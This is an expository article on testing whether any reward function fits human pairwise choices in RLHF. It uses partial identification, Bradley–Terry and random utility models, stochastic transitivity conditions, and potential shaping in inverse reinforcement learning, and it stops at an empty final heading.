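# Testing whether any reward function fits human choices: partial identification and misspecification

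## Reward functions, human choices and sets of possible answers

A reward function assigns a number to each response or behaviour of a system, with higher numbers for better ones. Economists call the same object a utility function. Developers of language models seldom write one down. Instead, they show people pairs of responses, record which response each person picks, and infer a reward function that would explain the picks. Often many reward functions explain them equally well, and sometimes none does. Partial identification, a branch of econometrics that Charles Manski began to build in the late 1980s, handles both situations. Researchers who use it find the whole set of answers that fit the data under stated assumptions. If the set is empty, at least one of the assumptions is false.

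### From comparisons to a trained language model

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe in three stages in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first fine-tune a model that has learned to predict text on good example answers. They then collect comparisons from labelers, people who see a prompt with two responses and pick the better one. In one record from PRISM, a dataset of such feedback, the question was who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and warned that political positions can change, and the labeler preferred that answer. People find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, which is a large part of why developers ask for comparisons. The labels are still judgments made under instructions and time pressure, and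 *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

The comparisons train a reward model, a network that estimates a reward function. Developers typically start from a pretrained language model, swap its output layer for one that produces a single number, and adjust the network until picked responses tend to score above rejected ones. In the last stage the reward model steers the language model. The language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The objective is

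$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response, $\pi$ the language model's distribution over responses and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the distribution it started from. The second term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a penalty for moving far from the starting point. Developers need it because the reward model makes mistakes, and unrestrained training can push the language model towards responses that score well and that people would dislike.

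Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons, but Liu and colleagues point out that it keeps the same assumptions about how rewards produce choices. Other methods use an AI model to write the labels. Rawat (2026) observes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that the preferences then come from that model rather than from a sample of people.

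### The Bradley–Terry model

Getting from picks to rewards takes a choice model: a set of assumptions that link reward functions to choice shares. A choice share is the proportion of choices in which one option wins over another, here in the whole population of possible choices and not just in a sample. The standard choice model in RLHF is one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. For two responses A and B to a prompt $x$,

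$$P(A \succ B \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)}+e^{r(x,B)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The left-hand side is the share of choices that go to A. This share is 50% when the rewards are equal and approaches 100% as A's reward increases relative to B's. Solving the formula for the difference in reward gives the log-odds of choosing A. If people choose A 60% of the time, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so A's reward exceeds B's by $\log 1.5 \approx 0.41$. The link function is $\sigma$, which converts a difference in reward into a share.

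This model assumes that one reward function underlies every labeler's choices. Liu and colleagues note that labelers differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. The model also assumes logistic noise. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula from a labeler who perceives each response's reward plus a random error and picks the response with the higher total. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the difference between two errors follows the logistic curve, which gives the formula. Errors with a different distribution would give a different link function. Finally, the model treats labels as independent, so the probability of a label does not depend on which labeler gave it or what that labeler chose before. The training objective relies on this assumption when it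 adds up the log-probabilities of the labels.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists much the same assumptions and acknowledges that they often fail in practice. One defence is that they were never meant literally. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the formula as a local approximation to a complex feedback process, without implying that human values are really scalar or logistic. That position is reasonable, but it leaves open whether the choices themselves could ever show that the approximation is bad.

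### What unlimited data would reveal

Two problems keep a developer from knowing the reward function. The first is sampling error. A thousand labels give only a rough estimate of a choice share, and more labels improve it. The second is identification, which remains a problem however many labels the developer collects. The economist Tjalling Koopmans separated the two in 1949 by imagining that the researcher already knows the exact probability distribution behind the observations. Anything the researcher still can't determine is a problem of identification. Manski (2026) writes in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* that more data cannot solve such problems, though better data may ease them.

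The Bradley–Terry model only partially identifies rewards, though the ambiguity is mild. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the differences between rewards unchanged, so the choice shares stay the same too. Zeng and colleagues note that no unique reward function maximises the likelihood unless one fixes the reward of some reference response. This hardly matters for training, because the language model that maximises the objective above gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$, and a constant added to all the rewards for one prompt cancels out.

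It is harder to identify who holds which preference. A 60% share for A could mean that every labeler picks A six times in ten, or that 60% of labelers always pick A and 40% always pick B. If each labeler gives only one label, these two populations cannot be told apart, however many labels are collected. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites Qin and colleagues for the more general result that pairwise choices cannot identify hidden types of labeler, and that recovering them requires rankings of three or more responses.

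For most of the twentieth century researchers treated identification as all or nothing. Either the data and assumptions pinned a quantity down or they did not, and in the second case one added assumptions until they did. There were exceptions. Ragnar Frisch bounded the slope of a regression line in 1934 for data with measurement error. In 1954 Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey worked out worst-case errors for surveys with missing answers, though Cochran later judged the figures too large to be useful. Manski returned to missing answers in 1989. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, retells his example, a survey of homeless people in which interviewers could find only some of the original sample six months later. What share of the whole group now had a home? The people whom interviewers found settle part of the answer. For the others the share could be anything from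 0 to 1, so

$$P(\text{home}\mid \text{found})\,P(\text{found})\;\le\; P(\text{home})\;\le\; P(\text{home}\mid \text{found})\,P(\text{found})+P(\text{not found}).$$

The interval is as wide as the proportion of people missing. It assumes nothing about why they are missing, and Molinari points out that worst-case bounds of this kind carry no risk of relying on a false model. In the programme Manski developed from these bounds, the researcher starts with the data and the weakest credible assumptions, reports the range, and then adds stronger assumptions one at a time to show how much each narrows it. Stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible, which Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility".

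The same reasoning applies to labelers. Suppose 60% of them chose A over B, but the interface had no "no preference" button, and up to 30% of labelers had no preference and picked an answer anyway. If 30% had no preference and all of them picked A, only 30% of labelers truly prefer A. If nobody without a preference picked A, the full 60% truly prefer it. The share who truly prefer A therefore lies between 30% and 60%, and a million more labels of the same kind would not narrow this range. By the same argument, between 10% and 40% truly prefer B. The choices therefore don't establish which answer more labelers prefer, since in the first case 40% prefer B and only 30% prefer A.

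The 30% figure is invented, but survey researchers have long worried about the problem it illustrates. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews six decades of evidence that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964 Philip Converse found that people's answers on several political issues at different times were only weakly correlated, and later researchers found that adding an "I don't know" option changes the results considerably. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse response record real preferences. They expect problems mainly with value-laden questions, such as whether a response is harmful or politically neutral.

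The interval from 30% to 60% is an identified set, which means it contains all the values of the unknown that fit the population choice shares under the stated assumptions. When the unknown is a reward function, the identified set contains every reward function that fits, or every distribution of reward functions that fits if people may have different ones. An identified set is sharp if it reflects everything the data and assumptions imply. An outer set reflects only part of that and may be too large. The two intervals above together make an outer set. They allow 30% to prefer A while 10% prefer B, which would leave 60% with no preference, twice the permitted share. Outer sets are often much easier to compute, but Molinari warns that a false model is harder to detect with them, since a set that is too large may be nonempty when the sharp set is empty.

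### Assumptions that choices can contradict

If the developer assumes that labelers without a preference choose by tossing a coin, then at most half of the 30% went to A, and the interval shrinks to between 45% and 60%. No choice share could contradict this assumption, because the data always fit a population in which everyone has a preference. Manski calls such assumptions non-refutable. They can shrink the identified set but never empty it. Molinari's example is the common assumption that missing answers resemble the observed ones. A non-refutable assumption can still be false, and other kinds of evidence may count against it. In two datasets of human feedback, Ghafouri and colleagues found that labelers' inconsistency was skewed in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent labelers reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Those data include ratings as well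 as choices, so they do not test the coin-toss assumption directly, but they make it hard to accept without further evidence.

An assumption is refutable if some possible data would contradict it by leaving the identified set empty. In a medical example from Manski, the data of three clinicians, taken separately, put their patients' survival probability in the intervals 0.4–0.7, 0.2–0.6 and 0.5–1. If one assumes that the probability is the same for all three groups, it must lie between 0.5 and 0.6, where the intervals overlap. With labelers, the intervals might not overlap. Suppose a second team compares the same A and B and chooses A 95% of the time, again with at most 30% undecided. Its interval runs from 65% to 95%, while the first team's ended at 60%, so no single number fits both. Either the teams differ in their true preferences or more than 30% of the labelers on at least one team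 were undecided. The empty set shows that the assumptions cannot all hold, but not which one to drop.

### Three responses and a test

The smallest case in which choices can contradict the Bradley–Terry model has three responses, A, B and C, to one prompt, and a choice share for each pair. With only A and B, the model can fit any share strictly between 0% and 100%, because some reward difference corresponds to it. If 60% choose A over B and 60% choose B over C, each share implies a reward difference of 0.41, so A's reward must exceed C's by 0.81, and A must beat C in 69.2% of choices. If it does, the identified set consists of the rewards $(c+0.81,\; c+0.41,\; c)$ for every number $c$. If A beats C in 80% of choices instead, the set is empty and the choice model is misspecified, meaning that it is false of the people who made the choices.

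That reasoning used exact population shares, which nobody has. In a sample the third share will almost never equal the predicted one, even if the model is true, so a researcher has to ask whether the mismatch is larger than chance would produce. A specification test does this. In Molinari's formulation the null hypothesis, which the test keeps unless the data speak strongly against it, is that the identified set is not empty:

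$$H_0:\ \text{identified set} \neq \varnothing \qquad\text{against}\qquad H_1:\ \text{identified set} = \varnothing.$$

The size of such a test is the chance that it rejects a true model, and its power is the chance that it rejects a false one. Researchers fix the size in advance, usually at 5%, and the power then depends on how false the model is and how much data they have. If A beats C 80% of the time and Bradley–Terry requires 69.2%, a simple test of size 5% catches the discrepancy only about a third of the time with 100 independent choices per pair, and about 85% of the time with 400. A failure to reject in the smaller study would therefore be very weak evidence for the model. Manski also objects to the conventional error rates, which the theory of testing does not justify. A developer who stands to lose more by trusting a false choice model than by doubting a true one might well accept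 a larger size to gain power.

An empty set can show that the choice model is false, in which case there is no reward function of the assumed kind for the trained network to estimate. It cannot show whether the fault lies with the single reward function, the logistic curve or the independence of the labels. A non-empty set means that some reward function fits the choices, but that function need not describe anyone. Molinari warns that a false model can even produce a small set, which a researcher may mistake for precise knowledge. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) gives an example with a single pair of options, where Bradley–Terry always fits. Thirty per cent of a population strongly prefer one option, and the other 70% prefer its rival by a negligible amount. Standard reward modelling gives the rival the higher reward, although the minority's option has the higher average utility.

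## Choosing which model of human choice to test

An empty identified set is evidence against the choice model the researcher assumed, but a less restrictive model may still fit the same labels. So the researcher first has to decide which model to test. The models differ mainly in how they explain why choices vary. Some attribute the variation to random error around one reward function. Others allow some pairs to be harder to compare, or labelers to want different things.

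### One reward function, with and without a known curve

The strictest model is a single ranking that every labeler follows without error. Every choice share must then be 0% or 100%, so one dissenting label refutes the model. Nobody expects human feedback to pass this test. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) use a relaxed version, which requires at least 90% of the choices on every pair to agree with one ranking.

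The Bradley–Terry model allows errors but requires their rates to follow a particular curve. If A beats B in 70% of choices and B beats C in 70%, the model requires A to beat C in 84.5%. Thurstone's 1927 model has the same structure but assumes normally distributed errors, so it requires 85.3%. A researcher would need tens of thousands of choices per pair to tell the two predictions apart, and a developer would have little reason to care about the difference.

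It therefore makes sense to assume only that the link function is increasing and see what the data can still rule out. A's lead over C in reward is the sum of its lead over B and B's lead over C, so it is larger than either, and A must beat C in more than 70% of choices. If A beats C in only 60%, the data rule out Bradley–Terry, Thurstone and every other single-reward model with one increasing link function. Many proposed improvements on Bradley–Terry have a similar limitation. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) notes that even reward models with several dimensions usually combine them into one score before comparing options, which still requires preferences to be transitive (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C).

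*Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) derives a further restriction that a model with an unknown link function places on comparisons among four responses. If A beats B more often than C beats D, then $r(A)-r(B) > r(C)-r(D)$. Adding $r(B)-r(C)$ to both sides gives $r(A)-r(C) > r(B)-r(D)$, so A must beat C at least as often as B beats D.

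Their counterexample is a buyer choosing among four cars that travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre. The buyer always takes the more economical car if the gap is 10 kilometres or more, and otherwise goes by comfort, with some error. The first car beats the second in 6 of 8 choices, and the third beats the fourth in 5 of 8. If a single reward function explained these choices, the first car would beat the third at least as often as the second beats the fourth. But the first beats the third in 7 of 8 choices, while the second always beats the fourth, so no single reward function fits, whatever curve converts reward differences into choice probabilities. A labeler who rejects any response with a serious factual error, and otherwise judges by style, could easily produce the same pattern.

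### Strong, moderate and weak stochastic transitivity

Three older conditions from psychology restrict the choice shares directly, without mentioning rewards. Write $p_{AB}$ for the share of choices in which A beats B, and suppose that $p_{AB}$ and $p_{BC}$ are both at least one half. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) defines the conditions as follows:

$$\text{strong: } p_{AC}\ge \max(p_{AB},p_{BC}),\qquad \text{moderate: } p_{AC}\ge \min(p_{AB},p_{BC}),\qquad \text{weak: } p_{AC}\ge \tfrac12 .$$

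Shares that satisfy the strong condition also satisfy the moderate one, and shares that satisfy the moderate condition also satisfy the weak one. Every single-reward model with an increasing link function satisfies the strong condition. The choices among the four cars also satisfy it, even though no such model fits them, so the strong condition is looser than the assumption of a single reward with an unknown increasing link function. The weak condition requires only that majority preferences do not form a cycle.

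The economist Shuhua Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, matches each condition to an account of how a person chooses. Under the strong condition, a choice share depends on the two rewards and nothing else. The other two conditions make room for pairs that are hard to compare:

$$p_{AB}=F\!\left(\frac{r(A)-r(B)}{c(A,B)}\right),$$

where $F$ is an increasing curve and $c(A,B)$ is the difficulty of the comparison. Two laptops that differ only in colour are easy to compare. Two that differ in brand, operating system, speed and storage are hard, and choices between them will be closer to 50% even if one laptop is much better for the buyer. The moderate condition corresponds to difficulties that behave like distances, so that comparing A with C is never harder than the other two comparisons added together. He and Natenzon (2023) give this model its behavioural foundations, and *Measuring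 Stochastic Rationality* (2023) lists several familiar special cases, among them Tversky's elimination by aspects, in which people discard options one attribute at a time. Under the weak condition the difficulties can take any positive values.

In a snack experiment that Si reanalyses, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% and KitKat over Fruit Snacks 61%. The strong condition requires at least 84% for the last pair, so it fails (setting sampling error aside). The moderate condition requires at least 58% and holds. Si also constructs a population that would produce the same shares even though nobody in it finds any comparison hard, so the failure doesn't establish that people find it hard to compare a chocolate bar with a fruit snack. In this population, 58% rank KitKat first, M&M's second and Fruit Snacks last, and another 3% rank KitKat first and M&M's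 last. The remaining 39% rank Fruit Snacks first, with 23% of the population putting KitKat second and 16% putting M&M's second. If everyone follows their ranking without error, the three shares are exactly 84%, 58% and 61%.

### The random utility model

That population is an instance of the random utility model, in which each choice follows some ranking and the rankings vary with fixed frequencies. If $\nu(\rho)$ is the frequency of ranking $\rho$, then

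$$p_{AB}=\sum_{\rho\,:\,A \text{ above } B}\nu(\rho).$$

Drawing a ranking at random and choosing the option it places higher is equivalent to giving each option a randomly varying utility and choosing the one with the higher utility, as long as ties have probability zero. *Primary Facets of Order Polytopes* (Doignon and Rexhep, 2015) attributes the proof to Block and Marschak. The rankings may belong to different people, or to one person on different occasions.

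Machine-learning papers often use the name "random utility model" for something much narrower, which causes confusion. In Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, a random utility model has one fixed score per option plus independent noise, which makes it a single-reward model. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) proves that models of this narrow kind satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, which the general model can violate.

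What the general model forbids is easiest to see with three responses. Take the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A". No ranking makes all three true, since that would be a circle, and no ranking makes all three false, since that would be the reverse circle. Each ranking therefore makes one or two of them true. Averaging over any population of rankings gives the triangle condition:

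$$1\;\le\; p_{AB}+p_{BC}+p_{CA}\;\le\; 2 .$$

*Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* states that, for up to five options, some population of rankings fits all the shares if every set of three satisfies the condition. With more than five, further conditions are needed. Doignon and Rexhep count 40 inequalities in a complete list for five options, 910 for six, 87,472 for seven and at least 488,602,996 for eight. Davis-Stober, Doignon and colleagues (2017), in *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows*, doubt that anyone will find a manageable list for every number of options, because a related ranking problem is NP-hard (no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case). Researchers can still test the model without such a list, as Kitamura and Stoye did for consumer demand in 2018.

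### What each model allows for three responses

The table shows which shares for A over C fit each model, given the shares for A over B and B over C. The last column gives the chance that all three shares fit the model if each is drawn at random between 0% and 100%. Si reports this chance for the weak condition and for random utility, and the other figures follow from the same geometry.

| Choice model | A over C, if the other two shares are 70% and 70% | A over C, if they are 80% and 60% | Chance that random shares fit |
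|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking, no errors | nothing fits | nothing fits | 0% |
| Bradley–Terry | 84.5% | 85.7% | 0% |
| One reward, unknown increasing link | above 70% | above 80% | 25% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | at least 70% | at least 80% | 25% |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | at least 70% | at least 60% | 50% |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | at least 50% | at least 50% | 75% |
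| Random utility | at least 40% | at least 40% | 67% |

If labelers choose A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% of the time and A over C 60% of the time, these shares rule out every model in the table except the last two. They satisfy the weak condition because 60% is a majority. They satisfy random utility because the shares for A over B, B over C and C over A are 70%, 70% and 40%, which sum to 1.8, below the limit of 2. For example, a population produces these shares if 60% of labelers rank the options ABC, 10% rank them BCA, 10% CAB and 20% CBA.

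The models from Bradley–Terry down to weak transitivity are nested, each a special case of the next. An errorless ranking is the limit of Bradley–Terry as the gaps in reward grow without bound. Random utility is not part of this sequence, but it contains Bradley–Terry. This is because adding Gumbel errors to the rewards ranks all the responses at once, so Bradley–Terry shares always come from some mixture of rankings.

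With three or more responses, neither random utility nor weak transitivity implies the other. Suppose A is chosen over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 60%. These shares satisfy weak transitivity, but the shares for A over B, B over C and C over A sum to 2.2, and no mixture of rankings can give a sum above 2. Now suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 60% of choices. The majorities form a cycle, so weak transitivity fails, as does every other model in the chain, but the same sum is 1.8 and random utility fits.

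The stricter models in the chain need more options before they can fit choices that random utility cannot. He and Natenzon show that neither moderate utility nor random utility contains the other, but by Si's calculations the moderate model fits nothing beyond random utility until there are six options. A single reward function does so only once there are seven. Si's example has seven options in a row, each of which beats the next two slightly more than half the time and all later ones almost always. One reward function can fit these choices, but random utility cannot, because a population of errorless rankings cannot split almost evenly over nearby pairs and also agree almost unanimously about distant ones.

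### Consistent labelers and cyclic shares

The 60% circle can arise without any labeler being confused. If three labelers rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB and never make a mistake, the first and third prefer A to B, the first and second prefer B to C, and the second and third prefer C to A. Their pooled labels form a circle in which each preference has a two-thirds share. Ramon Llull noticed in the thirteenth century that votes can combine in this way, as Chawla and colleagues recount, and Condorcet later formalised the paradox. The three shares sum to 2, the maximum for any population of consistent rankings, so no such population can produce a circle with equal shares above two thirds.

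Zeng and colleagues use the same arithmetic to argue that Bradley–Terry wastes data, since the model might hold for any one of these labelers but cannot hold for all three together. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that the best Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda count, which is equivalent to their average share of wins against the others. With these labelers, every response wins half of its comparisons, so the reward model gives all three responses equal rewards, even though no labeler is indifferent between any two of them.

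Pooling can also hide inconsistency. Suppose one labeler prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and another has all three preferences reversed. No ranking fits either labeler's preferences, but their pooled shares are 50% on every pair, which Bradley–Terry fits perfectly with equal rewards.

Wasson and colleagues found something close to this in language models. They had five models judge which of two moral violations was worse, using 12 sets of short scenarios per model, and read the choice probabilities directly from the models' outputs. Only 13 of the 60 sets were compatible with random utility. After averaging over each model's 12 sets, four of the five models were compatible with it, including Gemini, which had not been compatible on any single set. Averaging would work the same way on labels from people.

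If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A in 80% of choices each, the sum is 2.4 and random utility is refuted. No population of rankings with fixed frequencies could have produced those labels. That isn't enough to call the labelers irrational. The triangle condition assumes that the same mix of rankings lies behind all three pairs, so it can fail because different groups of people labeled different pairs. The shares could also come from labelers who each have a ranking but find one comparison hard. Si's analysis allows for a labeler who always picks A over B and B over C but tosses a coin between A and C. That labeler satisfies weak transitivity. If that labeler is pooled with two others who do the same for the rankings BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A in 83.3% of choices each.

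A single person can also choose in a cycle without error by following a sensible rule. Suppose the responses rank, from best to worst, ABC on accuracy, BCA on clarity and CAB on tone, and a labeler always picks the response that is better on two of the three criteria. The labeler then chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* similarly explains cycles by saying that different attributes dominate different comparisons. The test shows that no ranking describes these choices. One could still argue that the labeler ought to weigh the criteria differently, but whether people ought to have a ranking is a question about rationality that can't be answered from choice shares.

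### Strict and permissive nulls

The main argument for testing Bradley–Terry itself is that developers use it. If it fails, the reward model was trained on an objective that misdescribes the labels, even if a looser model fits them. A stricter model also takes less data to reject when it is false, because it makes sharper predictions. With the earlier shares of 70%, 70% and 60%, and 100 independent choices per pair, a simple test of size 5% rejects Bradley–Terry more than nine times in ten. A comparable test of strong transitivity rejects only about half the time, because the observed 60% is 10 percentage points below the minimum that condition allows, but 24.5 points below the Bradley–Terry prediction. More data would not help reject weak transitivity or random utility, because the shares satisfy both.

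Rejecting a strict null doesn't identify the cause, and with enough labels even the gap between 84.5% and 85.3% becomes statistically significant. Rejecting a permissive null rules out far more. Si shows that, for up to six options, the random utility model fits exactly the same choice shares as a population in which each labeler has a personal reward function and makes errors that depend only on those rewards. Rejecting random utility in pooled labels from six or fewer responses therefore rules out every such population. For pooled labels, random utility seems the better null for testing whether individual labelers are consistent, because disagreement among them cannot by itself cause a rejection.

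However, rejecting the strict model is not evidence for any particular permissive one. Chawla and colleagues asked seven language models to compare 50 items on each of four tasks, which included judging jokes and the populations of US cities. A single ordering with any increasing link function failed to fit the choices in nearly all cases, and it still failed when they held the prompt wording and the order of the options fixed. Mixtures of several Bradley–Terry orderings often predicted the choices better. But in eight of the 28 combinations of language model and task, the fitted mixture put almost all its weight on one ordering, so it did not capture what violated strong transitivity in those cases.

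How permissive a null is also depends on the number of responses. Random shares pass weak transitivity 75% of the time with three responses, 37.5% with four and about 12% with five, because the fraction of possible majority patterns that form a ranking shrinks. Passing with three responses is therefore weak evidence, and a researcher who wants a permissive null that random shares would usually fail should collect comparisons among more of them.

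Individual data would remove much of the ambiguity, but they are hard to collect. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* tested whether each person's choices fitted a mixture of rankings, using 15 choices from each participant on each of ten pairs. Si notes that such rich data are rarely feasible, which is why most researchers pool choices across people. Where individual data exist, the strict null becomes more attractive, because differences between people can no longer explain a failure.

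The choice of model also depends on the system's purpose. Wasson and colleagues suggest the 90% standard for high-stakes settings governed by a protocol, where one ranking should apply every time, and random utility for systems that serve people with different moral commitments. Developers also have a reason not to weaken the assumptions too much, because a reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared. Shah and colleagues studied how accurately one can estimate the choice shares for all pairs of items from a single comparison per pair. As the number of items grows, the error shrinks almost as fast under strong transitivity as under Bradley–Terry. Under moderate or weak transitivity, the worst-case error does not shrink and is within a constant factor of the error with no assumption.

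## Working out which reward functions fit the choices

A choice model turns choice shares into restrictions on rewards, and the number of reward functions that satisfy them depends heavily on the model. Suppose a researcher knows the exact population shares for three responses to one prompt: people choose A over B 60% of the time, B over C 70%, and A over C 77.8%. Bradley–Terry and two models with weaker assumptions all fit these shares, but each allows a different set of reward functions.

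### Bradley–Terry and the additive constants

Bradley–Terry fixes rewards up to an additive constant. For these shares, the rewards are roughly $(c+1.25,\; c+0.85,\; c)$, where $c$ can be any number.

Each group of responses connected by comparisons has its own constant. If labelers compare A with B and D with E, but never compare across the two pairs, the pairs have separate constants and the data cannot show whether A is better than D. Rawat describes the rewards as identified only on the comparisons that the data cover. Labelers almost never compare answers to different prompts, so in ordinary feedback data each prompt has its own constant. A developer who uses a single score threshold for all prompts to decide which answers to keep is relying on whatever constants the network happened to learn.

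Liu and colleagues point out that if the reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, comparisons identify only the weights that affect differences in reward. Two answers to a French prompt are usually both in French, so comparing them doesn't show how much labelers value French.

Choices can reveal how much better A is, and not just that it is better, because labelers make mistakes. If they never made any, their choices would reveal only the order of the rewards. Bradley–Terry assumes that people err less often as the gap in reward widens, so the size of the gap can be inferred from the error rate. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that noisy comparisons of this kind leave less ambiguity than noiseless ones, but they add that the result depends very heavily on the exact form of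 the noise.

### Trusting only the majority

In 1975 Manski proposed a much weaker assumption for choices between two options. Labelers may make errors of any kind, and more of them on some pairs than on others, as long as the better response wins more than half the time:

$$r(A)>r(B)\iff p_{AB}>\tfrac12 .$$

The shares above then imply only that $r(A)>r(B)>r(C)$. To compare this with the other models, set C's reward to 0 and A's to 1. Under Bradley–Terry, B's reward is 0.68. If only the majorities count, it can be anywhere between 0 and 1. A model with one unknown increasing link function for all pairs narrows the range to between 0.5 and 1, because B's 70% share against C implies a larger reward gap than A's 60% share against B.

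The difference matters when a system faces uncertainty. Suppose it can either return B or use a method that produces A or C with equal probability, for an average reward of 0.5. With one unknown link function, B is better under every reward function in the set, but with majorities alone, the set also includes reward functions that make the gamble better.

*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) shows that if the comparisons are varied enough, rewards can be identified up to a constant for each prompt and one positive scale factor for all prompts, even when the link function is unknown. This is because the reward difference between responses A and C must equal the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C. If an increasing curve $m$ converts the true differences into another set that fits equally well, then $m(u+v)=m(u)+m(v)$, so $m$ must be a straight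 line through zero. The developer doesn't need to know the scale factor if they decide in advance how far the language model may move from its starting point, instead of fixing the penalty weight $\tau$.

Majorities alone don't identify a single reward function, because any function that puts the compared responses in the same order fits equally well. Kallus concludes that this assumption can rarely identify anything much more complex than a weighted sum of features. For weighted sums, each majority rules out some of the weights. Suppose the reward is accuracy plus $\theta$ times brevity, both measured in points. If most labelers give up 2 points of brevity for 1 more point of accuracy, $\theta$ is below 0.5. If most give up 1 point of accuracy for 5 more points of brevity, $\theta$ is above 0.2, so the identified set is the interval between 0.2 and 0.5. If most labelers also refused to give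 up 1 point of accuracy for 6 more points of brevity, $\theta$ would have to be below 0.17 and the set would be empty. With real data, a researcher can use Manski's maximum score estimator, which finds the weights that correctly predict as many individual choices as possible.

Without features, the set is empty only if the majorities form a cycle, so only violations of weak stochastic transitivity can refute the assumption.

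### Demonstrations and potential shaping

People also reveal preferences by doing a task themselves. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from such demonstrations. Economists study nearly the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both literatures. In both fields, many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. The ambiguity is worse than with comparisons, because an action may be valuable in itself or only for what it leads to.

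A support worker receives a vague complaint. An immediate answer is worth 5 and ends the conversation. A clarifying question is worth nothing in itself, but it allows the worker to give an answer worth 10 at the next step. If rewards one step later count for 90% as much, asking is worth $0+0.9\times 10=9$, so the worker asks. The worker would behave the same way if they enjoyed asking questions, so that the question itself was worth 9, and got nothing from the answer that followed, because asking would still be worth 9 in total and an immediate answer 5.

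These two reward functions differ by potential shaping, a transformation that Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999:

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $a$ the action, $s'$ the next state and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The potential $\Phi$ can assign any number to each state, but it must be zero once the task is over. In the example, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and $\Phi$ is 10 in the state after the question and 0 elsewhere. The reward for the question becomes $0+0.9\times10-0=9$, and the reward for the later answer becomes $10+0-10=0$.

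Over a whole course of action the added terms cancel, except for the very first:

$$\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=-\Phi(s_0).$$

Every course of action that starts in the same state therefore gains or loses the same amount, and the best one stays the best.

Noise in the behaviour doesn't help distinguish reward functions that differ by potential shaping. The standard noisy model gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the action's value with its later consequences included. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by $\Phi(s)$, which cancels in the probabilities just as the constant does in Bradley–Terry. Kang (2026) gives the short proof in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* and credits the converse to Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and to Cao and colleagues (2021). The converse is that, when rewards depend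 on the state and action alone, two reward functions that produce the same noisy behaviour in one environment always differ by potential shaping. In the simplest case, answering a single prompt, no state follows the response, so shaping only adds a constant for each prompt.

Choices in a second environment can distinguish reward functions that fit the choices in the first equally well. Suppose the worker moves to a channel where customers never reply to questions. Under the first reward function, asking is worth 0 there, so the worker answers at once, but under the second it is still worth 9, so the worker keeps asking. Data from both channels would rule out one of the two functions. A developer who had seen only the old channel could not predict what the worker would do in the new one.

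Skalse and colleagues show that the problem can be more severe if the reward also depends on which state follows the action. Behaviour in one environment then reveals only the average reward of each action, so a guaranteed reward of 5 looks the same as an even chance of 10 or 0 until the probabilities change. They prove that, for every state and action whose consequences differ in a new environment, the old data may place no constraint on the new average reward.

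Comparing parts of a task can remove the ambiguity. According to the same paper, comparisons of whole courses of action from the starting state still allow potential shaping, but Bradley–Terry comparisons of fragments determine the reward of every possible step. In the example, a labeler could compare the clarifying question alone with an immediate answer. The first reward function gives the question 0 and the answer 5, while the second gives the question 9 and the answer 5. This works only if the labeler judges the question by itself, because a labeler who imagines the good answer that would follow will prefer the question under either function.

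### Feasible reward sets

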